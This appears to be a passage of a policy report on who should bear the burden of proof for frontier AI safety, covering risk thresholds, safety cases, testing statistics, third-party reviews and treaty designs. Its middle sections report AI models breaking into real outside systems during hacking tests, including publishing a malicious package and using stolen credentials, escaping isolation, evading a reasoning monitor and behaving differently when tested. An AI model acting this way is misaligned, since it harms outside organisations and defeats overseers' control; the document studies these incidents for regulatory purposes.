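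The result depends heavily on the ratio of H to B. Wasil and colleagues suggest illustrative limits of 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power. The first limit makes sense under the error-cost rule if H is about 100,000 times B, and the second if it is about 1,000 times B, though they do not derive the limits this way. If delaying a model costs $10 billion, the second ratio implies a harm of about $10 trillion, somewhat less than a tenth of annual world output. A severe pandemic could do that much damage, but phishing emails improved with AI would not.

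The formula also leaves out fairness. Some legal scholars would use similar calculations to decide when courts may restrict people for crimes they might commit. *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (Jellema, 2025) critically examines this approach. If the feared crime were terrible enough, the calculation could justify locking up a thousand people to stop one of them from committing it. Refusing to let a company train a model is a much smaller imposition, since nobody loses their liberty and the company can keep selling its existing models.

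### Delay has victims too

Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, can do great harm. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects superintelligence to be able to cure diseases and reverse ageing. In his simplest model, people alive today can expect to live another 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, unless it kills everyone immediately. In this model, launching it raises their life expectancy if the chance of that catastrophe is below 97%.

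This calculation uses the error-cost rule with different numbers. Each person loses 1,360 years if the world wrongly refuses superintelligence and 40 years if it wrongly allows it, so the highest acceptable risk is 1,360/1,400, or about 97%. The same formula can support almost any policy, depending on the inputs. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33%.

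The 97% figure comes from comparing an immediate launch with never launching at all, but a developer that fails to prove safety can try again later. In Bostrom's other models, which allow for waiting while safety research continues, the best choice is in many cases a delay of a few years, or longer if the initial risk is very high and research is slow. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die in a year. One percentage point of extinction risk is equivalent to more than 80 million deaths among people alive today. If superintelligence could have saved all 62 million, a year's delay is worth it if it reduces the risk by one percentage point, but not if it reduces it by half a point.

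Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations, and including them would make extinction much worse. His surgery analogy also assumes that a patient can weigh the risks and consent, but most of the people a training run could endanger have no say in it. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who was 58 when he replied to Bostrom, thinks the race to superintelligence threatens his chances of reaching 65. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls Bostrom's position abhorrent in present circumstances.

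Delaying one training run would, in most cases, do far less harm than the delay in Bostrom's example. A regulator that refuses one model leaves existing models available, and the developer may be able to make the next one safer within months. But if regulators keep refusing models for decades, the delays add up, and Bostrom's objection becomes much stronger.

The precautionary principle holds that people should guard against serious harm before they have full proof of it. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment adopted a mild version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and activists drew up in 1998, went further and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

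The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle give no guidance, because every option carries risks. Keeping a new drug off the market protects patients from its side effects but leaves others without treatment. If precaution means avoiding any action that might cause serious harm, it rules out both approving the drug and refusing it. Regulators may also notice only one of these harms, because patients injured by a bad drug can complain to the press, while patients whom an unapproved drug would have saved may never know it existed.

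Sunstein's criticism is strongest against a duty to prove safety for every AI product. He accepted a narrower "anti-catastrophe principle" for cases where the worst outcome is terrible and nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes, provided regulators also consider the risks and costs of the precaution itself. Loss of control over AI could be such a case. But Bostrom thinks superintelligence could protect people from engineered diseases and other global threats, so not building it might also lead to catastrophe. Advocates of putting the burden on developers have to argue that a catastrophe from building it is more likely or harder to reverse than one from not building it.

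### What silence proves

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed why a seller's silence can be revealing. Their argument can be adapted to AI. Suppose five developers have test results showing risks of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in 1,000, which they may keep secret but cannot falsify. If all of them stay silent, a regulator can only assume the average, 3 in 1,000. The developers with risks of 1 and 2 then publish, because their results are better than the average. The average among the remaining three is now 4 in 1,000, so the developer with a risk of 3 publishes too. The developer with a risk of 4 follows for the same reason, and the regulator can infer that the last one has the worst result.

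Under these conditions a regulator can fairly treat silence as a bad sign. However, the argument assumes that every developer has results to disclose, that disclosing them costs nothing and that the regulator can check them. The accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that silence becomes less revealing if some parties may have no information. A developer with bad results can then stay silent and be mistaken for one that has no results.

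An innocent party may also be unable to produce proof, as Iraq was in 2003. In *Apples and Oranges*, Kaye (1987) discusses a hypothetical lawsuit in which a bus hits a woman, and her only evidence against the Blue Bus Company is that it runs 80% of the buses in town. Kaye thinks a court can hold the lack of other evidence against her if she could easily have found more, but that it is much less clear she should lose if she had a good reason for having none.

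A frontier developer can usually supply training records and test results as evidence. If it refuses, a regulator has good reason to be suspicious, although the company may also want to protect trade secrets. The regulator has much less reason to be suspicious if the developer fails to prove how a model will behave in the future and no other developer could prove it either.

The disclosure argument supports a duty to produce evidence, but it does not by itself put the burden of proof on developers. Refusing a model because the evidence is inconclusive is justified only if a missed danger would be much worse than a false alarm.

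### When models broke into real systems

Security tests at the American company Anthropic show that an AI system can do harm that nobody planned and few rules would have covered. According to the company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), three Claude models broke into the systems of three outside organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. In September 2026 Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident, from January.

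The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to find data hidden on another machine. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the company and the contractor that built the tests had left the models connected. The instructions also did not specify which systems the models could attack.

In one test, the model Claude Mythos 5 found instructions telling a fictional company's staff to install a software package that did not exist. It created a malicious package with that name and uploaded it to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model then used credentials stolen from one of them to enter a security company's database.

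Early in the run, the model wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then concluded that the internet was simulated. Anthropic later re-ran parts of the test with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model's behaviour hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, wrote in its reasoning that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise and attacked it.

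A compute limit or a duty to declare training runs would not have covered this. Hacking is illegal in most countries, but criminal law usually requires intent. Anthropic was running the kind of safety test that regulators want, and nobody there meant to attack these organisations.

An obvious reply is to write better rules. Anthropic thinks the incidents would not have happened if the test systems had been isolated from the internet as intended, and that clear limits on what the models could attack would probably have helped too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes including more monitoring and new requirements for outside testers. An international agreement could make such measures compulsory, and inspectors could check whether a laboratory had followed them.

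But two other incidents that summer would have needed different rules. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in its own hacking tests. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute has since stopped allowing internet access by default. OpenAI had isolated its models, but they escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A rule requiring isolation would have prevented the institute's incident but not OpenAI's.

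A broader rule could forbid developers from letting a model enter outside systems without permission. It would cover all these cases, but inspectors could prove a violation only after a break-in. To act earlier, they would have to judge whether a developer's precautions were good enough for a particular model, which is close to judging a safety case.

The incidents also weaken the case for affirmative safety. Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious, so a safety case that relied on them could have persuaded a regulator and still been wrong. The break-ins happened during testing, so a rule that required proof only before release would have applied too late. The incidents show that an AI system can cause harm without its developer breaking an obvious rule, but because the damage was limited, they are much weaker evidence about how likely a catastrophe is.

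### Finding violations in time

Anthropic discovered the break-ins slowly, even though it had the records. It found the January incident in August. It found the other three, the earliest from April, in late July, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review 141,006 test runs. The review found them in about a day, so the delay came mainly from not looking. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed anything until Anthropic told them. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

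An outside inspector, with less access and fewer records, would probably have done worse. This supports demanding proof in advance, but only for some harms. Anthropic could help the affected organisations repair the damage, but if an AI system helps someone release a dangerous virus, discovering the violation three months later does little good.

Penalties can still deter harm that inspectors discover late. In 1984 the legal economist Steven Shavell compared safety regulation with liability, which makes companies pay for the harm they cause. Liability has an advantage when a company knows more about its risks than a regulator does, because the company can then decide for itself which precautions are worth taking. This complicates the disclosure argument, which treats the developer's greater knowledge as a reason for more regulation. But Shavell also found that liability fails to deter if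 the harm could exceed everything the company owns. No AI company could pay for a global catastrophe, and there might be no functioning court to order it to.

Defenders of violation-based oversight can also reply that inspectors may spot large training runs early, because such a run occupies a huge data centre for weeks or months and uses a great deal of electricity. If an agreement caps compute, inspectors might find an illegal run in time to stop it. This is a good reply when the main danger comes from runs above the cap.

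Monitoring compute is less useful for training runs that the agreement permits, because detecting a run does not show whether it is dangerous. Monitoring also misses much of what happens after training. Each of Anthropic's incidents involved a single copy of a model working for about 10 to 34 hours, which takes very little compute compared with training.

Companies can watch their models more closely than outsiders can. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch and block the behaviour in these incidents. A different monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated.

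Anthropic's search also points to a problem with judging developers by the evidence they present. A company that never reviewed its old records would have had fewer incidents to report, so its safety case could have looked stronger. A regulator that wants honest evidence has to require developers to search for problems, without punishing those that search most thoroughly.

### Small companies and careless rivals

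A duty to prove safety may protect large companies from competition, because they can afford lawyers, safety researchers and outside audits. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has similarly alleged "regulatory capture". A $20 million safety case, for example, would add 2% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but double the cost of a $20 million one.

A compute threshold reduces this problem, because most small companies never train a model large enough to reach it. The largest developers would then face the hardest questions, since their models are the most capable. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, so increasingly powerful models fall below a fixed threshold. If regulators lower the threshold to keep up, the rules cover smaller companies again. Large companies may also help write the standards and favour evidence that they already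 know how to produce.

A bigger worry is that careful developers will wait while careless ones go ahead. Suppose a careful developer is about to finish a model with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Making it wait would cut that risk to 0.5%, but a rival whose model has a 3% chance of causing one might finish first. Assume that only the first model finished affects the risk. If the rival has a 50% chance of finishing first, the wait raises the overall risk from 1% to 1.75%. In this example, making the careful developer wait lowers the overall risk only if the rival has less than a 20% chance of finishing first.

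This is a serious objection to one country acting alone. If an agreement puts the same burden on all the leading developers and inspectors can find those that ignore it, careful companies have much less to fear. A weakly enforced agreement could be worse than none, because cheats would carry on while honest developers waited.

### Gathering evidence first

Policymakers who don't know how dangerous frontier AI is could begin by finding out more. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned, recommended a "trust but verify" approach. California followed much of the report's advice in Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026.

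SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. All covered developers must publish information about each new frontier model when they release it and report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

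California's law makes developers produce and disclose evidence but does not make them prove that a model is safe. A company may release a model unless another law forbids it, and the state must prove any violation, such as a company's failure to follow its own plan.

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning with an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in bad policies, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices, because they have much of the technical expertise, and gives public bodies powers to check their claims. The evidence can then guide later laws. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

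The approach has a good answer to the objection that regulators would demand proof without knowing what proof to ask for. It also avoids a problem with refusing models by default. Regulators rarely learn whether such a refusal was a mistake, because nobody finds out whether a model that was never trained would have been safe.

If inspectors must prove violations, the first evidence that a model was dangerous may be a disaster. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticises the law for not requiring companies to reduce the risks they find. A developer could comply by following a weak plan of its own. Waiting for evidence makes sense only if warning signs appear before a catastrophe and governments can act on them in time.

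Singer and colleagues write that risks which used to be hypothetical have become serious and documented, citing unauthorised access to outside databases as an example. They support SB 53 as a first step and want further steps to follow. They expect many governments to want confidence that a model has passed proper safety tests before allowing its deployment. They also think California will have to respond to the possibility that AI could fully automate AI research. Progress might then become so fast that the next dangerous model arrives before lawmakers have studied the reports on the last one.

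## Can a developer show that a frontier model is safe?

A regulator that put the burden of proof on developers would have to tell them what to prove and what evidence it would accept. Wasil and colleagues drafted an answer in 2024. In their scheme, regulators list the large-scale harms they want to prevent and set a risk threshold for each, and a developer has to show that its work keeps every risk below the threshold. They offer these thresholds as examples:

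| Example threshold | Harm |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | Widespread loss of control, AI-enabled biological weapons, AI-enabled cyberattacks or another major threat to national security |
| 1 in 10,000 | Misinformation that threatens democratic institutions, or a widespread increase in discrimination |
| 1 in 1,000 | An unprecedented concentration of power, or an economic shock that society has not prepared for |

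The thresholds do not scale with the size of the harm. Loss of control could mean human extinction, yet it has the same threshold as a major cyberattack. Under the error-cost rule, a harm a thousand times worse would call for a threshold about a thousand times lower. Wasil and colleagues present the figures only as illustrations, but whoever sets the real thresholds would face this problem. The thresholds also apply to each developer separately, so the total risk grows with the number of developers. If ten developers each ran a 1 in 100,000 risk of loss of control, the total would be about 1 in 10,000.

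### Behaviour, internal workings and training

Wasil and colleagues describe three kinds of technical evidence. One is behavioural evidence, which comes from observing what a model does. Testers give the model many different tasks, and "red teams" try to provoke dangerous answers. In a "sandwiching" experiment, a novice trains a model by rating its answers, and an expert then checks whether the model has learned to do the task or only to say what the novice will believe. For instance, if a layperson has trained a model to give medical advice, a doctor can tell whether the advice is right or merely sounds right. The experiment imitates a future in which people supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

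Cognitive evidence concerns a model's internal workings. Two models can give identical answers even though one follows instructions consistently and the other follows them only when it infers that it is being observed. Wasil and colleagues suggest training both kinds, then checking whether a developer's tools can tell them apart using only cases where their answers match. In a harder version, the developer has to find an unknown number of deceptive models among a hundred. This is a sensible way to test a tool before relying on it, but passing shows only that the tool can detect deception that researchers planted, and deception that arose by accident might look different.

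Developmental evidence comes from how developers built the model. Ideally, they would use a training method with a mathematical guarantee that the model stays within certain limits. Nobody had such a method for frontier models in 2024. Wasil and colleagues also knew of no research on models' internal workings that could yet meaningfully strengthen a safety argument. Much of their scheme therefore described evidence they hoped developers would one day have.

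They would also examine the organisation. A developer might have to show that its model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would be hard to steal, and that it could shut the model down in an emergency. It might also have to pass an assessment of its safety culture like those the IAEA carries out at nuclear plants. Companies can supply this evidence today, but like the development records for aircraft software, it mostly shows how careful they are, and a careful company can still build a model it does not understand.

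### The parts of a safety case

A regulator also needs an argument that connects the evidence to the threshold. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts:

- The objectives define what "safe enough" means.
- The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives.
- The evidence supports the arguments.
- The scope sets out the conditions under which the case holds.

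Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe unless the developer's argument convinces them otherwise. They also expect the argument to address outcomes and not only the developer's process. A developer that has used the best available tests still has to explain why good results from those tests make a catastrophe unlikely.

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for an imaginary model, trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, that anyone with a free account can use. The objective is to show that the model has less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The case covers the model, its users and its safeguards, including an AI assistant that reports suspected misuse to staff. It also allows for some improvement after release, such as from a year of better prompts and add-on software. If the model improves by more than this, the developer has to write a new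 case.

The sketch relies on what Buhl and colleagues call an inability argument, that the model lacks the capability to cause such a disaster. Experts define "red lines", capabilities that would make a disaster possible. The developer provides test results, reports from outside red teams and forecasts to show that the model does not cross them.

This evidence does not yield a figure like 1 in 10 million. Suppose the developer is 99% sure that the experts drew the red lines in the right places. To meet the objective, the yearly chance of a disaster if the lines are wrong would have to be below 1 in 100,000, and nobody has data on that. Buhl and colleagues' sketch shows how easily a precise objective can be paired with far less precise evidence, though they do not claim that it would be sound or sufficient, even for models of that time.

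For more capable models, a developer could argue that its safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the model would not use its capabilities to cause it. Both claims are harder to support than the claim that a model is unable to cause the harm. If a model keeps failing at a task after skilled people have tried hard to make it succeed, that is fairly good evidence that it cannot do the task. But when a model could do great harm and has so far behaved well, testers have to work out why. Buhl and colleagues concluded in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of systems with much more dangerous capabilities.

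### What 300,000 clean tests would prove

Suppose a developer tries to meet the 1 in 100,000 threshold by testing alone. In each trial the model gets a task, and the developer records whether it does something catastrophic in a simulated setting. If the probability of failure in one trial is p, the probability of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p once a model with that rate would have had at most a 5% chance of passing every trial:

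(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

For a threshold of 1 in 100,000, this means about 300,000 trials without a failure. An AI company could afford that many short conversations. If the model failed once, the company would need about 474,000 trials in total to reach the same confidence. Even a model with a true failure rate of one in a million, a tenth of the threshold, would have a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300,000 trials.

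The computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini explained in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that testing can support modest claims about software reliability, but not the extremely low failure rates that some critical systems need. If the only evidence about a program is that it has run for some time without failing, the chance that it will run for as long again without failing is only about 50%. They also thought that engineers' other methods could not establish such low failure rates.

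For AI, 300,000 trials would be enough only if the threshold applied to a single task, which is a very generous reading. If it applies to everything the model does, a model that will carry out a billion tasks must have a failure rate below 1 in 100 trillion per task. Confirming that would take about 300 trillion trials, 300,000 times the number of tasks the model will carry out.

The formula also assumes that trials are independent and representative, but trials of frontier models are neither. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a flaw that makes one copy fail will make the others fail in the same circumstances. If testers generate 300,000 prompts from 100 templates, they may learn little more than they would from 100 trials, which can rule out only failure rates above about 3%.

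The trials would be representative only if they resembled the model's actual use. Ordinary users will bring tasks that no tester imagined, and malicious users will search for inputs that defeat the safeguards. Random testing would almost certainly miss a safeguard-defeating phrase that turns up by chance once in 10 billion conversations, but after someone posts the phrase online, people could use it thousands of times a day.

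The result of a safety test can depend heavily on the test conditions. Anthropic found break-ins in about one in 47,000 of the test runs it reviewed, but most models in those runs presumably had no way to reach the internet. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Mythos 5 had internet access and went beyond the intended scope in about one run in five. The tasks and models differed, so the comparison is rough, but the first figure would have been badly misleading as a general failure rate.

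Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. This was the main concern of METR (2026), an American organisation that evaluates frontier AI, when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March.

A developer could try the aircraft engineers' method of estimating a rare risk from the rates of failures that are common enough to measure. Suppose the model attempts something catastrophic in one task in 1,000, and a monitor misses one attempt in 100. If the two are independent, the combined risk is 1 in 100,000 per task, and the developer could check both rates with a few thousand trials instead of 300,000. But a capable model might make an attempt only when it expects the monitor to miss it. The monitor would then offer no protection, and the risk would be 1 in 1,000. The method works much better for aircraft partly because pumps and sensors don't choose when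 to fail.

### Anthropic's case and its reviewers

Companies have nevertheless begun to write something close to safety cases. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) is an early example. It concludes that there is a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that substantially contributed to a later catastrophe. METR reviewed the report with fairly wide access. Anthropic gave it an unredacted copy and a critical review by Anthropic staff, answered its questions in writing and let it interview key employees.

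In a separate report in February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was also very low. In May, METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion but not with the argument for it. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used the model. METR thought the survey had too few respondents and poorly framed questions, and it found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". More fundamentally, Anthropic had overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up AI research before fully automating it.

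METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on the original report. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of the model, and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated an important field of research. A regulator could use such evidence too. But the lack of public reports was evidence only because Anthropic had already released the model, so a regulator deciding before release could not have relied on it.

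Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, made a more elaborate argument about misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It supported its conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm was low with eight claims. Some are about the models, which Anthropic considers unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects all their behaviour without anyone noticing. Others are about safeguards, which it considers likely to prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment it already knows about, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent one if a model were misaligned throughout and nobody knew. The argument therefore depends heavily on no such model existing.

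Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking the models in question are not misaligned: its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, the details of how it trained these models, and its tests of them. The strength of the combined case depends on whether the same mistake could undermine all four. Suppose a reviewer starts at 50% and thinks each piece of evidence is four times as likely to look reassuring if the model is aligned than if it is misaligned. If the four are independent, the probability of misalignment falls to about 0.4%. If all four would miss the same problem, and so count as a single piece of evidence, it falls only to 20%. The chance of a catastrophe may be far lower than either figure, because a misaligned model need not cause one, but a developer would need support from another part of the argument to show that the chance is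 close to 1 in 100,000.

METR published its conclusions on 20 October in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The three reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and METR says that Anthropic's comments did not change the conclusions.

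Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards or on training meant to make the models behave well. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples in the internal version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

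Whether Anthropic would have met a burden of proof with this report depends on the standard. If a regulator had required only that the risk was more likely than not to be low, METR's best guess would have been enough for approval. If it had required 95% confidence, a review like this would have been grounds for refusal. The reviewers did not quantify the risk, so their review does not support a claim that it was below 1 in 100,000.

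A model that is too weak to cause a catastrophe is safe in that respect even if it is misaligned and badly monitored, but this argument will become less useful as developers make their models more capable. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Developers may be able to rely on inability for only a short time.

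### How much outsiders can check

METR's access has improved since the October review. Anthropic has given six METR staff company hardware, workspace and almost the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors, and has no veto over METR's published risk analysis, according to Akinai's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), a Japanese news report.

METR had wider access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but the public version omits most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic redacted it, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. But much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so readers had to trust METR's reading of it.

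In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that the field is ready for safety cases and audits. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that companies' statements about loss of control are too vague to verify or disprove. For example, a company may report good scores on behavioural tests when its training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra wants outside investigators to spend less time checking companies' arguments and more time producing their own evidence, which they would publish as fully as possible. Competitors could then copy safety methods that work, independent scientists could join the debate, and everyone could see which evaluators were good.

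This order of work is reasonable for scientists but less helpful to a regulator with a model waiting for approval, who has to choose a default outcome whether or not the science is ready. Cotra thinks that in the meantime companies should slow down when they need to in order to manage the risks.

### Safety cases at OpenAI

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. During the pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documents before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability adds complexity, making it hard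 to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

Asking for a safety case during training matters because some harm can happen before release, as the summer's break-ins did. But a case for continuing training is harder to write than a case for release, because the developer has to predict what the model will become and can't yet test the finished version.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reported that the company had introduced safety cases and now requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. Frontier training runs have no live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually look for ways out of the sealed systems where it trains new ones. A central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

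Some of these claims are easy to check. For example, an outside inspector could order a halt and time it. But whether 35 seconds is fast enough depends on what the model could do in that time, which is the uncertain part of the argument.

OpenAI also judges its own safety case. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, adopted in April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The people who wrote the Nimrod safety case also worked for organisations that wanted the aircraft to keep flying. Staff with access to the evidence can still find problems that outsiders would miss, and OpenAI's pause shows that the company will sometimes stop even when stopping puts it at a disadvantage. But competitors and governments cannot require it to stop if its leaders accept a weak safety case.

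Anthropic has already moved away from a commitment of that kind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that the company was criticized for dropping its promise to slow down or stop, whatever its rivals did, if it could not provide enough assurance about risk. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company needed the flexibility. The change suggests that it is hard for a company to keep a duty that no competitor shares, though a critic could equally take it as a sign that Anthropic did not expect to meet its own standard.

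### Is the duty a ban?

Opponents of affirmative safety argue that it would in effect ban frontier AI. If nobody knows how to show that a model is safe, no model could meet the requirement. Some add that regulators would not stop the whole industry, so they would instead accept proof of something easier and less important, such as a model's politeness, or approve thousands of pages with little information about the danger.

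Whether requiring developers to prove safety amounts to a ban depends on the standard of proof and the risk threshold. No developer can currently show with 95% confidence that the risk of loss of control from a frontier model is below 1 in 100,000, so a rule that required this would be a ban. A rule that required only that the risk was probably low might have allowed Anthropic's models of July 2026. Under a rule between these two, developers might get approval while their models are too weak to cause a catastrophe, then lose it as the models improve.

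Some advocates accept a ban, at least on the most powerful systems. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. In this view, a safety rule can be justified even if nobody can satisfy it, because the lack of proof is the reason for waiting. Wasil and colleagues suggest that if researchers find a way to build AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety, governments may need to require such guarantees for all models above some level of capability.

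Accepting a ban makes clear what the policy sacrifices, and for superintelligence the sacrifice may be justified, but it is hard to know when the ban would end. A demanding but achievable standard gives companies a reason to fund safety research, since they can sell the model once they meet it. If they think they will never meet it, they gain more by lobbying for a weaker rule or moving abroad.

Others would require more evidence as capability rises. Under OpenAI's two-level framework, if a model reaches "High" capability in a dangerous field, the company must reduce the risks sufficiently before deploying it. At "Critical" capability, it must also do so during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring all developers to show adequate safeguards at each of a series of thresholds before going further, according to *OpenAI proposes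 shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI has not said where the first threshold would be or how a developer could pass.

Graduated standards answer much of the objection, because they exempt weaker models and give developers time to learn to write a good safety case. They do not help with the most capable models, for which developers have the heaviest duty and can no longer argue that the model lacks dangerous capabilities. Someone also has to decide when a model has crossed a threshold, and METR's November review shows that a developer and a well-informed reviewer can disagree about this.

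Raman and colleagues favour "good, not perfect" thresholds that regulators can use before the science is settled. They suggest, for example, comparing a model with a suitable base case, such as what people could do without it, and asking whether it increases the risk minimally or substantially. For misuse, this is much easier to measure than absolute risk, since researchers can compare how far novices get with and without the model. The choice of base case matters a great deal, because if each new model were compared only with its predecessor, ten models that each raised the risk by 20% could all pass as small increases while together making it about six times as high.

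A third group of commentators thinks "proof" is the wrong word and would give developers a "burden of evidence" instead. For example, a company might report that fifty specialists had spent six months attacking its model, describe what they tried, and hand over the results. Any serious developer could meet this burden, so it would not amount to a ban. It would also give regulators far more evidence than they usually have now.

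But this is the duty to produce evidence. It does not settle what happens if the specialists find nothing and the regulator still cannot tell whether the model is safe. If the model may go ahead unless the regulator can show what the specialists missed, the burden of proof is on the regulator.

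## Where proposed AI agreements place the burden

An agreement that relies on evidence about AI systems has to settle who submits the evidence, who judges it, how convincing it must be, and what happens if the judges are still unsure. Few published proposals answer all four questions. The main designs compare as follows:

| Design | Who submits evidence | Who judges it | Standard | If the judges are unsure |
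|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on compute | The developer's state | An international technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors | A number of FLOP | Chips stay off |
| Approval of safety cases | The developer | An international body | Not specified | The run waits |
| Conditional treaty | The developer and government testers | National AI safety institutes | "Unacceptable risk", not defined | Unclear |
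| Ban on superintelligence | Not specified | Scientists and the public | Broad consensus and strong public support | The ban stays |
| Certification of states | The state | An international organisation | International standards | Probably no certificate |
| Checkable claims | The state making the claim | The other state | Depends on the claim | Not specified |

### A limit on compute

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the draft as a treaty. The United States and China would at first be the only members of its Executive Council, and a technical body under the Council would coordinate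 inspections.

The draft bans training new models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of the compute that probably went into GPT-4. A developer that wants to use between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs permission. Its government reports the run in advance, estimates the compute and gives the technical body supervised access to all the training code and data. The run may start only if American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre both approve it in writing. They check that the developer uses only techniques from an approved list, but either can also refuse for other reasons, which the draft does not specify. A French company would therefore have to satisfy two foreign governments, each of which could set its own standard.

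Smaller training runs would need no approval. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Anyone with a larger cluster would have to keep it in a declared data centre under inspection.

The MIRI draft places much of the burden of proof for its compute limit on chip owners, whereas inspectors enforcing an ordinary arms-control rule would have to show that someone had broken it. If the technical body cannot get enough assurance that a cluster is staying within the rules, the owner must switch the chips off, even if nobody suspects a violation.

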